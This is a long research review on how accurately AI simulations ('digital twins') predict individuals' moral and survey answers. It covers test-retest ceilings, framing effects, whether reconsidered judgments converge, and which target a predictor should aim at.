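Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins of 2,058 American adults from their answers to a long series of questionnaires on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. It then tested the twins on 17 tasks, most of them classic experiments on biases in judgment. The twins predicted participants' answers with 71.7% accuracy. Participants who repeated the tasks a few weeks later matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy.

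The AI twins scored 71.7% for accuracy, compared with 81.7% for people's own answers on a retest. Random guessing scored 59.2%, because the scoring gives partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 83%, because it is off by one step out of a possible six. The twins therefore covered only 56% of the distance from random guessing to retest accuracy, even though their score was 88% of the retest score.

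Comparing a predictor with random guessing is more generous than comparing it with always giving the most common answer. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale, random guesses score 67% on average, while always guessing the middle scores 75%. Measured from random guessing, Park and colleagues' best simulation would have covered 85% of the distance to people's own consistency, instead of the 67% it covered when measured from the most common answer. The twins' 56% and this 85% are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different tasks and scoring, but they suggest that the twins did worse.

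Retest accuracy can again be lower than the ceiling. With partial credit, the best prediction is the median (the middle value) of the answers a person might give. The average gap between two independent answers is at least as large as the average gap between an answer and this median, but at most twice as large, because the gap between two answers can't exceed the sum of their gaps from the median. The smallest possible average error is therefore between half the retest error and all of it. Here the retest error is 18.3 points, so the ceiling is between 81.7% and 90.9%. If the ceiling is 90.9%, the twins covered only 40% of the distance from random guessing to the ceiling.

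The twins also failed to show several human biases. One question offered a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing the person who takes it, against a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Another question described a doctor's risky decision to operate. People judged the decision more favourably when the patient survived, much as they do in cases of moral luck, but the twins judged it about equally either way. Asked to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct figure, so a misleading number shown beforehand could not skew their estimates.

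These are prediction errors even where the twin's answer is more defensible. But the twins did not avoid every bias. Like people, they were more willing to gamble in the disease problem when the options mentioned deaths.

### New questions for the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 later experiments with the participants in that study, covering 164 outcomes, from willingness to share misinformation to views on hiring by algorithm. With the same kind of partial credit, the twins, which were given hundreds of each person's answers about their personality and preferences, scored 74.8%. This was barely more than the 74.6% scored by a language model given only 14 demographic facts about each person. A model given no personal information scored 73.4%.

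The twins ranked people somewhat more accurately than the model with demographic facts did. Their answers correlated with people's at 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for that model. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

Peng and colleagues identify five distortions. Twins' answers are too close to those the language model would give for anybody, and they rely on demographic stereotypes. Twins also represent some groups better than others, have ideological biases of their own, and are more rational than real people.

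Park and colleagues ran similar checks on their own simulations and got better results. Their best simulation matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. But the simulation built from demographic facts matched the real person's answers 61% of the time and those of the simulation with no personal information 75% of the time.

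A better language model explains part of the difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues' combined simulation scored 68.3% with GPT-4o, about four and a half points less than with Claude Opus 5.5. The bigger reason is probably that their model was given answers to questions much closer to the ones it had to predict. On the economic games, where it had no similar answers to draw on, their simulations also failed to distinguish between individuals. Five of the authors have stakes in companies that build such simulations, though the design and the first analyses predate those companies.

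AI simulations still tie people's attitudes too closely to their ideology, which matters especially for moral predictions. Across 92 political and social attitudes, real people's answers correlated with their ideology at 0.26 on average, compared with 0.38 for the best simulation and 0.57 for the one built from demographic facts. The simulations are therefore more likely to be wrong about a conservative who supports abortion rights or a liberal who supports the death penalty.

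The simulated answers also varied less than real ones, with 87% of the spread. A predictor that always gives a person's usual answer will vary less than the person does, so this isn't necessarily a fault. A conventional statistical model that Park and colleagues trained on the survey answers had a similar spread (85%) and was about as accurate as the simulation.

### People who keep changing their answers

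Keswani and colleagues trained AI models on the kidney choices, some on one person's choices and others on the whole group's. The AI models' error rates were 5 to 16% higher for people whose repeated answers and session models were both unstable than for people whose answers and session models were both stable.

The models may have identified the unstable people's usual answers just as well and still made more errors in predicting their choices. Suppose a model identifies the usual answer correctly on 90% of choices for everyone. Its predictions will match 86% of the choices of someone who gives their usual answer 95% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), but only 74% for someone who gives it 80% of the time, a difference of 12 points in the error rate. Researchers could check whether this explains the gap by scoring the models against each person's usual answer to the repeated choices.

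Prediction errors also grew over time for the unstable group. Noise alone would not cause this, so the increase suggests that these people changed how they chose within about two weeks. If they were revising their views, training the model on more recent answers would make it match them again, but if they were getting tired, the model would learn to imitate a tired person.

The survey simulations were also least accurate for two groups whose own answers changed unusually often between the two waves: people who had not finished high school and people with household incomes under $10,000. Part of what looks like bias against a group may therefore come from a lower limit on how accurately its members' answers can be predicted. That lower limit could still reflect a real disadvantage if, for example, those participants found the questions harder to interpret.

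### Why predicting average ratings looks so easy

Much of the early optimism about AI and moral judgment came from predicting people's average ratings rather than individuals' judgments. Dillion and colleagues reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023) that the moral ratings of GPT-3.5, now several generations old, correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings of 464 scenarios.

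A model can reach a correlation like that without any information about individuals. Suppose that shared reactions to the scenarios account for 40% of the variance in one person's ratings, and the person's own views and noise account for the other 60%. The average of 100 people's ratings then has a reliability of 0.99. A model that correlates with this average at 0.95 would correlate with a single person's ratings at only about 0.60 (0.95 × √0.40), unless its errors resembled that person's own views. If the scenarios range from murder to a white lie, a model can also get a high correlation largely by putting the extremes in the right order.

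Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, illustrate the difference between predicting averages and predicting individuals by imagining a set of perfect predictions shuffled among the participants. The average and spread of the predictions would stay the same, but they would no longer carry any information about who gave which answer. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 of the experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, they found a similar pattern, in which the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people departed from the average. Newer models and richer personal information improved some measures, but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers researchers would need.

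An AI system may not be the best predictor of group results. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey, which had asked different people the same questions. The public results were closer to the distribution of the participants' answers than any of the simulations were. But predicting that everyone would give the most common 2022 answer was right for only 56.3% of individual answers, and the simulations were better at distinguishing between people.

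A high correlation can also hide large errors in the size of effects. One experiment in Park and colleagues' study described a nursing home employee who switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident. People who read that the switch was deliberate were more likely to choose a follow-up task about blame and punishment, with an effect of d = 0.41. The best simulation gave an effect of 0.81, and the simulation built from demographic facts gave 2.52. Across five experiments, the best simulation's effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92 but were typically about five times too large.

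In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder and colleagues slightly reworded moral scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning. People's ratings shifted accordingly, while language models' ratings stayed much closer to their ratings of the original scenarios. A model can therefore match average ratings of familiar cases and still miss a detail that would change people's minds.

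### When the predictor's own answers vary

A predictor's answers can also depend on wording, which lowers its measured agreement with people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, while people did not. On the same dilemma, such a model may advise against acting if asked whether to act, but advise acting if asked whether to hold back.

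Suppose a person may be asked either whether to act or whether to hold back, and has a 90% chance of favouring the action under either wording. A model that always answers "no" will be right 10% of the time on the first wording and 90% of the time on the second. If the two wordings are equally common, its accuracy is 50%, although the ceiling is 90%. A researcher who used only the second wording would conclude that the model had reached the ceiling.

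Random variation in the predictor lowers agreement as well. When Park and colleagues ran their GPT-4o interview simulations twice with the same prompts, the two runs gave the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 81% for the participants. The two runs with Claude Opus 5.5 agreed 96% of the time.

A model's own inconsistency lowers its accuracy. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to yes/no questions 90% of the time, and the model's usual answer is always the same as the person's. If the model's runs agree 79% of the time, it gives its usual answer about 88% of the time and matches the person on about 80% of questions (0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1). A model whose runs agree 96% of the time matches the person on about 88% of questions, eight points more, even though both models have the same usual answers.

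The newer model raised the accuracy of the interview simulations from 65.6% to 69.4%. After Park and colleagues corrected the correlations for noise in both the people and the simulations, they could no longer distinguish the two models on the General Social Survey. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from steadier answers rather than from representing the participants better. Steadier answers still help anyone who relies on a single prediction, but running the older model several times and taking its most common answer would be a cheaper way to get some of that benefit.

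However, repeating the same prompt does not show how a model responds to rewording. Park and colleagues tried several sets of instructions and levels of reasoning effort, which changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points, but they did not reword the survey questions. Toubia and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the order and labels of multiple-choice options can influence a model's answers too much. Asking the same question in several ways would reveal this kind of sensitivity. The model that always says "no" would look consistent however many times one wording was repeated, but it would contradict itself if asked both whether to act and whether to hold back.

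Wording affects people's answers, though, so it should affect a predictor's too. In the disease problem, the AI twins' answers shifted in the right direction on average when the wording changed. But each participant saw the same version both times, so nobody knows whether the twins whose answers shifted belonged to the people whose answers would have shifted.

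## Whether people's answers settle when they reconsider

People tend to make their moral judgments more consistent when they reconsider them. But they can do this just by sticking to whichever answer they gave first, and experiments on framing suggest that they often do. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether people would reach the same verdict after long reflection if they had started from a different answer.

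### A second look at matching cases

*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 study, provides the most direct evidence on reconsideration. It used pairs of cases that its researchers regard as morally equivalent. After two exploratory studies with 148 and 451 people, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,313 and preregistered their main tests. Participants rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale, then rated them all again. In the second round, one group saw every case on a separate screen and another saw each pair together. A third group also saw the pairs together, but first looked at their own initial ratings and said whether they were consistent.

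In the first round, 62% of the paired answers were inconsistent, but the researchers counted any difference between the two ratings, even a single point. Where the ratings differed, they were about 1.7 points apart on average. In the second round, people closed the gap completely in 46% of the inconsistent pairs and left it unchanged in 30%.

| | Cases seen separately again | Pairs seen together | Pairs seen together after a prompt |
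|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs: gap closed | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Inconsistent pairs: gap narrowed | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Inconsistent pairs: gap unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Inconsistent pairs: gap widened | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Average inconsistency score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average inconsistency score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction per person | 23% | 38% | 48% |

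The inconsistency score adds up a person's gaps over all five pairs, so it runs from 0 to 25.

People became more consistent even when they saw the paired cases separately again. Their average score fell from 5.11 to 3.68. If noise were the whole explanation, the score would have stayed about the same, because some pairs that had matched would no longer match. Noise alone would still close some of the gaps. About 38% of the pairs matched in the first round, so if people simply answered afresh, about 38% of the unmatched pairs might match the second time. This group closed the same share of its gaps.

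Seeing the pairs together helped more, raising the reduction from 23% to 38%, a statistically clear but modest difference (d = 0.27). The reduction was 48% with the prompt, but that further increase was not statistically significant. The other measures make the prompt look even less useful, since people closed about half the gaps with or without it. The percentages in the last row are sensitive to people who began with low scores, because someone who goes from one point to three counts as a 200% increase. Using the group averages instead gives reductions of 28%, 42% and 46%.

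People who admitted that their ratings were inconsistent were more likely to bring them closer together. But some who admitted it left their ratings unchanged, and others became more consistent without admitting it. The researchers conclude that flawed first answers are not enough reason to dismiss people's moral judgments as unreliable, because people can improve them when given the chance.

Two problems could weaken this conclusion. The researchers decided which cases were equivalent, but some participants may have thought hard about the cases, seen a moral difference between them, and deliberately kept their ratings different. Showing two similar cases on one screen also suggests that they belong together, so some participants may have matched their ratings because they guessed that this was the purpose of the study.

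### Noticing inconsistency in other people

People may not correct some of their inconsistencies because they don't notice them. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people. In both, participants were more likely to recognise inconsistency in someone else's moral judgments than in their own. In the first experiment, the same was true of non-moral judgments.

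The second experiment tested three explanations. The first was that people protect their own image. If so, having to account for their judgments should make them more honest, but it made no difference. The second was that people put more effort into checking others. They did spend longer on it, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the gap. The third was that people are too quick to call others inconsistent because they don't know the reasons behind others' answers. Luptakova and colleagues expected participants to have low confidence in their assessments of others if this were true, but found no support for it.

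So the cause is still unclear. LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025) reports the researchers' suggestion that people ask others to scrutinise their moral views. If the researchers are right, experiments in which people reconsider alone will underestimate how consistent people could become through discussion.

### Consistency without convergence

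Suppose someone reads the disease problem described in terms of lives saved and chooses the safe programme. Later they read the version about deaths, recognise it as the same problem, and choose the safe programme again. This person is *consistent*, because they gave the same answer to two descriptions of one choice.

A person's choice may also agree with their other answers. For example, they might avoid gambling with lives in every dilemma and endorse a principle against it. This is a stronger result than giving the same answer to two versions of the disease problem, which someone could do while still contradicting their other answers.

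But if the same person had read about deaths first, they might have chosen the gamble, chosen it again under the other wording, and then favoured gambles elsewhere to be consistent. *Convergence* means that they would reach the same verdict from either starting point. Only convergence shows that the starting point has stopped mattering, because consistency and agreement with one's other answers depend only on the answers the person actually gave. This is also why convergence bears on whether the person has a determinate considered judgment.

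LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, show that people's answers can be consistent without converging. They gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between, and measured how much each student enjoyed effortful thinking. Among the half who enjoyed it most, 79% chose the same programme both times, compared with 65% of the others.

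The wording of the first version they saw swayed the thoughtful students as much as everyone else. Overall, 25% of the students who first read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who first read about deaths. The thoughtful students were better at matching their first answer, but the wording had already influenced that answer, so their consistency doesn't show that thinking protects people from framing.

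Even if every student had been perfectly consistent and repeated their first choice, the gap between the two groups would still have been 32 points.

In an earlier experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 students one version of each of up to seven framing problems and asked half of the students to justify their choices. Wording affected the answers to all seven problems. The effect was not reliably smaller among students who had to give reasons, or among those who enjoyed effortful thought. Only some of the problems were moral, and the justifications were brief.

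Showing people both wordings of a problem at once doesn't seem to remove the effect of wording. Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021), in *Framing, Fast and Slow*, gave 1,846 people several kinds of framing problem over two sessions at least a day apart. Those who saw both versions of a problem together answered more consistently. But in a separate study that varied which version came first on the page, more people chose the certain option under both wordings when the version about gains came first. The researchers conclude that people anchor on the first description they read and fit their second answer to it.

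Suppose a participant in *Fallible but improvable* first rates two equivalent cases 2 and 5. They can close the gap by giving both a 2, both a 5 or both something in between, and their inconsistency score falls by three points whichever they choose. The drop shows that the two ratings now match, but not whether the participant would have chosen the same final rating if they had seen the cases in the other order.

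### Consistent in opposite directions

Reconsidering cases together can also lead different people to opposite positions. For *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017) recruited 300 people online and gave some of them a version of either the Switch case or the Drop case. Each act would kill one person, but diverting the boxcar would save three workers and dropping the man would save five. Among people who saw only one case, 75.5% of those given Switch would divert the boxcar and 41% of those given Drop would drop the man.

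A third group imagined both emergencies happening at once, with time to flip only one switch. In this group, 45% chose to drop the man, 37% chose to do nothing and 18% chose to divert.

Each option fits a different principle. Dropping the man saves the most lives, and doing nothing follows a rule against all harmful action. Diverting the boxcar fits only the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect. The answers to the single cases imply that at least a third of people would divert the boxcar but not drop the man. When people faced both cases together, only about half that many chose to divert the boxcar.

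Barak-Corren and colleagues think that people who compare cases look for a principle they can put into words. They cite earlier research in which most people could not explain why they judged two such cases differently. If so, some participants may have dropped the distinction because they couldn't defend it on the spot, without deciding that it was mistaken. Their answers could then become more consistent but move further from their considered judgment, since they might have found an explanation with a few more hours of thought.

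Judgments about fairness may split in a similar way. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, uses a model in which some people care most about equality and others about efficiency. The model predicts that thinking about what is right makes people's choices less selfish but pushes the two groups further apart.

A split like this doesn't rule out convergence, because convergence concerns each person separately. Each person, whether they chose to drop the man or to do nothing, might have reached the same answer from any starting point. Or their answer might have depended on which half of the scenario caught their attention first, and the percentages would be the same either way.

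### Whether thinking harder changes verdicts

Other experiments try to put people in a more reflective state before they judge. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, used three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the question is how long it took to cover half. Many people think of 24 days before they realise the answer is 47.

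In Pereira's (2024) *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, participants did puzzles either before or after judging three dilemmas about sacrifice. One dilemma was about smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding. People who did the puzzles first rated the sacrifices as more acceptable, at 3.77 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.25.

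Later attempts to replicate the finding mostly failed. Pereira describes one by Attie and Knobe in 2017, with about 300 people, in which the averages were 3.19 and 2.99, a difference in the original direction but too small to distinguish from chance. In a smaller attempt by Fereday in 2019, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction. Paxton and colleagues did replicate the result in 2014 with a different dilemma, but the statistics imply a sample of only 17 people. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts, both as failures.

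The failed attempts don't rule out a small effect. The averages in the 2017 attempt were uncertain enough that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about half a point. Solving puzzles about lily pads is also an indirect way to get people to reconsider a judgment about killing a baby, so the attempts may have failed because the puzzles didn't prompt enough reflection, rather than because reflection has no effect.

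Asking people directly to think about their reasons seems to have more effect. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments that compared people who thought about reasons with people who relied on intuition. Those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one. In the third experiment, thinking about intuitions did not have the same effect, so the result seems to depend on considering reasons and not just on thinking for longer. These findings fit poorly with the idea that reflection generally makes people favour the greater good.

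Even a reliable shift of this kind would not be evidence that people's answers converge. Suppose 70% of people approve of an act when cases are presented in one order, and 50% approve when they are presented in the other. If reflection lowers approval by ten points in both groups, many verdicts change, but the gap between the groups is still 20 points. An experiment that compares reflective people with unreflective people cannot show whether that gap closes unless it also varies where they start.

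### An experiment that would test for convergence

To test for convergence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different starting points, give them all a long time to reflect, and compare their final verdicts.

For example, half the participants could judge pushing the hiker before judging the switch, and the other half could judge them in the opposite order. Everyone would then spend several days on the same material, including other versions of the cases, the best arguments on each side and criticism from other participants. Suppose 70% of those who saw the switch first initially approve of pulling it, compared with 50% of those who saw the push first. If 60% of each group approve at the end, the order has stopped mattering on average. If the figures are still 70% and 50%, the order still matters, no matter how consistent each person's answers have become.

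The material would also have to come in random order, because the reflection itself could lead people to different answers depending on what they considered first. Someone who spends the first morning on one philosopher's arguments may read the next philosopher differently. In both experiments in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), people learned new moral rules from feedback on their decisions, and their preferences shifted towards those rules when applying them led to utilitarian choices.

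The experiment would also need participants who wait the same number of days without reflecting. If the gap closed among them too, it would probably be because people had forgotten the case they saw first.

Finding no gap would be weak evidence of convergence unless the study was large. When approval is near 50%, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap is roughly

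people per group = 4 / gap²

Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points takes about 4 / 0.2², or 100, people per group, while detecting a gap of five points takes about 1,600. Having two groups of 1,600 people reflect for several days would be expensive, which may be one reason nobody has done it.

Even if the final percentages are the same for both orders, the order of the cases could still have lasting effects on individuals that cancel out overall. Researchers could look for this by measuring people's general moral leanings beforehand and comparing the two orders among people with similar leanings. They could also bring everyone back a year later and start them from the opposite case, although many would remember their conclusions.

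Nobody seems to have run the full experiment on moral judgments, although some studies contain parts of it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman randomised the order of cases, but tested only a minute or two of reflection, which had no detectable benefit. The longest period of reflection in the framing studies that LeBoeuf and Shafir review is 50 minutes, in a 1997 experiment by Sieck and Yates. Participants who thought about a problem for that long and explained their choice showed weaker framing effects on some problems. On the disease problem, the two wordings still produced an 18-point gap. The gap was 40 points among the students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's first experiment, who had no such delay, though the two samples may differ in other ways. LeBoeuf and Shafir also point out that the long wait may have worked by distracting people from the original wording, which could be tested by having another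 group wait without reflecting.

A cheaper version would repeat the experiment in *Fallible but improvable*, randomise which case in each pair comes first, and compare the final ratings of people who began with different cases. This would test only a few minutes of reconsideration. But if the final ratings of people who saw the cases together still depended on which case they saw first, at least some of their new consistency would have come from fitting later answers to earlier ones.

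## Which answer a predictor should aim at

A predictor should aim to forecast how likely a person is to give each answer under each wording of a question. These forecasts are enough to work out the person's most likely next answer, their usual answer and how often rewording the question would change their verdict. They don't show what the person would decide after reconsidering, which researchers can only learn by having people reconsider. Which of these answers someone should act on is a separate question.

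### Six targets for one person

Suppose someone choosing between two kidney patients picks patient A 70% of the time under one wording of the question and 40% of the time under another. The two wordings are equally common, and the person's answers are independent of each other.

| Target | Best prediction | Ceiling | Data needed to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next answer, wording known | A under the first wording, B under the second | 65% | One new answer and a record of its wording |
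| Next answer, wording unknown | A | 55% | One new answer |
| Usual (modal) answer | A | 100% | Many answers, half under each wording |
| Full distribution of answers | A 70% of the time under the first wording, 40% under the second | An exact match | Many answers under each wording |
| Verdict only if both wordings agree | No verdict | 54% | One answer under each wording |
| Answer after reconsideration | Depends on the procedure | Unknown from these figures | The person's answer at the end of the procedure |

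Someone forecasting a survey or a vote needs to predict a person's next answer, whatever causes it. But a high score at predicting that answer can be mistaken for insight into the person's values. Here, the ten-point difference between 55% and 65% comes entirely from knowing how the wording sways the person.

The full distribution also shows how close the choice is. A hospital might act on a 95% preference but talk to the person first if it were only 55%. However, checking such a forecast for one person and one question takes many answers. To estimate the 70% figure to within ten points, a researcher would need about 80 answers under that wording alone.

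Researchers can instead check a predictor's *calibration* across many questions, with only one answer to each. A predictor is well calibrated if people choose A in about 70% of the cases where it gave A a 70% chance, and likewise for its other forecasts. However, a predictor that gave A a 55% chance under both wordings would also be well calibrated for this person, despite missing the effect of the wording. Its Brier score would be worse, but only slightly, at 0.248 compared with 0.225 for the better forecasts.

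It also matters whether a predictor is trying to match the distribution of a population's answers or of one person's. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, argue that AI systems should represent the range of a population's moral judgments instead of always giving the majority's answer. In 14 kidney choices, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the language models tested, which are now several generations old, did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This is a fair criticism of a system meant to represent the public. But copying the public's 17% could make a system worse at predicting one person, because much of that 17% may come from people who consistently disagree with the majority.

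### When a predictor knows the usual answer better than one reply reveals it

If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a single reply has an 80% chance of being that answer. The majority of three replies matches it about 90% of the time, because all three are the usual answer 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

A predictor that correctly identified this person's usual answer on 95 questions out of 100 would match their next reply on only 77% of the questions (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). Despite that score, it would be a better guide to their usual answers than a fresh reply from the person, or even the majority of three replies. It would still score only about 86% against the majority of three, because that majority sometimes differs from the usual answer.

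The usual answer is a sensible target for a system that will make many similar decisions on someone's behalf, since it leaves out their slips. It is less useful for close calls. The person in the table picks A 55% of the time overall, so the majority of three replies, each to a randomly chosen wording, would be A only 57% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 250 replies, divided equally between the wordings. Reporting only the usual answer would also make this person look the same as someone who picks A 99% of the time.

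### When one bias affects every reply

Collecting more replies helps only if their errors tend to cancel out. If a researcher asks the person in the table 25 times using the first wording, most of the replies will be A about 98% of the time. If another researcher asks 25 times using the second wording, most will be B about 85% of the time. The two researchers could each become confident about the person's usual answer but disagree about what it is.

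Using both wordings doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the usual answer then depends on how often each one appears. For this person, it is A if the first wording appears more than a third of the time and B if it appears less often. Anyone who claims to know a person's usual answer therefore needs to state the mix of wordings.

A bias can also be present under every wording. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes two kidney patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. Repeating the forced choice would probably produce very stable answers, and a predictor could match them almost perfectly. But the answers would hide that most people didn't think one extra drink a week should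 decide who gets the kidney.

### Counting only verdicts that survive rewording

A cautious scorer could count a verdict only if the person gives it under every wording. This suits decisions that can wait or that someone else can make when there is no verdict. The person in the table would pick A under both wordings 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4) and B under both 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6). That leaves no verdict 54% of the time, so "no verdict" is the best prediction. When there is a verdict, it is A 61% of the time (28 out of 46).

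Under this rule, ordinary noise can look like an effect of wording. Someone who picks A 90% of the time under each of five wordings isn't swayed by the wording, but will give five matching answers only 59% of the time. Comparing the person's usual answer under each wording would avoid this error, but would require many more questions.

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices depend on something arbitrary, such as which option is the default. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, assume that people who would choose the same option either way prefer it. Suppose 70 people out of 100 would choose A under one wording and 40 would under another, with each person's answer fixed for a given wording. If the first wording can only push people towards A, then 40 people choose A under both, 30 choose B under both and 30 switch. Of the 70 people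 who answer consistently, 40 prefer A, or 57%. Among all 100, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on what the 30 who switch prefer.

Goldin and Reck point out that counting only consistent choices gives no information about the people whose answers change with the wording. Researchers also cannot assume that those people have the same preferences as everyone else. In data on workplace pensions, employees' preferences about enrolling were related to how much the default swayed them.

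The results can be even more misleading if a wording pushes different people in different directions. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A, but 30 of them choose B only under the first wording, and the other 30 choose B only under the second. The remaining 40 prefer B and always choose it. Then 70 people choose B under each wording, and everyone who answers consistently chooses B, even though most people prefer A.

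### The answer after reconsideration

For a rare and serious decision, people may want a system to follow the answer they would give after thinking again. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict judgments of this kind, which people reach slowly by analysing a question, gathering information and talking to others.

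To score such a prediction, researchers need a procedure specific enough for others to repeat. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, developed one for choices about risk and tried it on 596 students making hypothetical retirement investments. They showed students pairs of choices that should match under a standard theory of rational choice. Where a student's choices differed, they asked whether the difference made sense and let the student change one choice, both or neither.

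About half of the pairs shown already matched, which let the researchers measure how often students changed an answer just because someone asked about it. The 237 students who came back for a second session changed matching choices 1.9% of the time and inconsistent choices 46% of the time. By the end, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22% to 8%. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that the variance of response errors fell by 70%, which suggests that reconsidered choices might be easier to predict than first ones. But that estimate assumes that the students' real preferences fit the theory perfectly, and moral choices have no equally accepted theory to define an error.

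The ceiling for the person in the table would depend on how reconsidering affects their answers. If they then choose A nine times in ten, whichever wording they see first, the ceiling is 90%. If they stick to their first answer, as some participants in framing experiments seem to, the ceiling stays at 65% for a predictor that knows which wording came first and 55% for one that doesn't. A different procedure might produce a different answer, so a developer who chooses the procedure may also influence the verdict.

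### The earlier answer, the later one or neither

When a person's answers change over time, an AI system could follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. Keswani and colleagues think the right choice depends on why the answers changed. The system should follow the later answers if the person has adopted new values, but not if their attention has drifted.

One proposal is to give recent choices more weight. Take the kidney volunteer who picks A in the first eight sessions and B in the last two. If each answer counts half as much as the one after it, the latest answer outweighs all the earlier ones together, so the system predicts B, but it also changes its prediction after every slip. If each answer counts four-fifths as much as the next, A still leads by 2.7 to 1.8, and a third B in a row would put B ahead. The developer's choice of weights therefore determines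 how quickly the system treats new answers as a change of mind.

If the two B's were slips, a different training method that tolerates noisy answers would be better. For a person who is still working out what they think, Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them more cases and waiting for their preferences to settle. If the person seems to weigh each case afresh because so much is at stake, a system could follow their current preferences and point out where their answers conflict.

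Asking people for their reasons would help tell these situations apart. If a volunteer says they now favour B because a friend's years on dialysis changed their view of waiting, the system has a good reason to follow the later answer. But people often can't explain the moral distinctions they make, so a poor explanation is weak evidence that a change was arbitrary. Asking could also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes any attempt to elicit someone's preferences as an intervention in how those preferences form.

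Kanwal and Tran worry more broadly that AI systems influence what people come to want. They argue that developers should govern this influence so that people endorse the resulting changes on reflection and are not manipulated. This influence is a problem for any rule that favours the latest answer. If a system tells someone that they will probably choose B, and they choose B partly for that reason, the prediction will look accurate. To detect this, researchers could withhold the prediction from some people and compare how the two groups' answers change.

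The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued for a compromise between earlier and later preferences. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* explains his view with the decision whether to become a parent, which may change what a person values. On this view, the person should give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. Future selves count because the decision affects them, and past selves may count because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

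These reasons are less convincing when the choice is between two strangers who need a kidney. The decision mostly affects the patients, so there is little reason to give the volunteer's past and future selves a say. A volunteer who now thinks their old view was a mistake would also probably not want it to count just because they once held it.

### Whether "undecided" should be an answer

A predictor should be able to predict that someone is undecided, because forcing people to choose can misrepresent what they think. In their first study, McElfresh and colleagues asked 122 people 15 questions about kidney patients. About half had to choose a patient, and the rest could also say they would flip a coin.

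| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| People who could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When people had to choose a patient, the more popular one got 83% of the choices. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, that patient's share was 89% if we leave out the flips and 77% if we count each flip as half a vote for each patient. Both differences from 83% are statistically significant. If the two groups were otherwise alike and the coin option affected only the people who used it, about 71% of the coin flips would have been votes for the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. Many people who chose the coin therefore probably leaned toward one patient but didn't want to decide on that basis.

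People can have different reasons for not choosing. The two patients may seem equally deserving, each may have a strong claim that the other lacks, or the person may not want to "play god". In a second study, no single explanation fitted everyone. Of 106 people who used the coin at least once, 29 were best fitted by a model in which people are undecided when the patients seem about equal, and 22 by a model in which they are undecided when both patients seem highly deserving.

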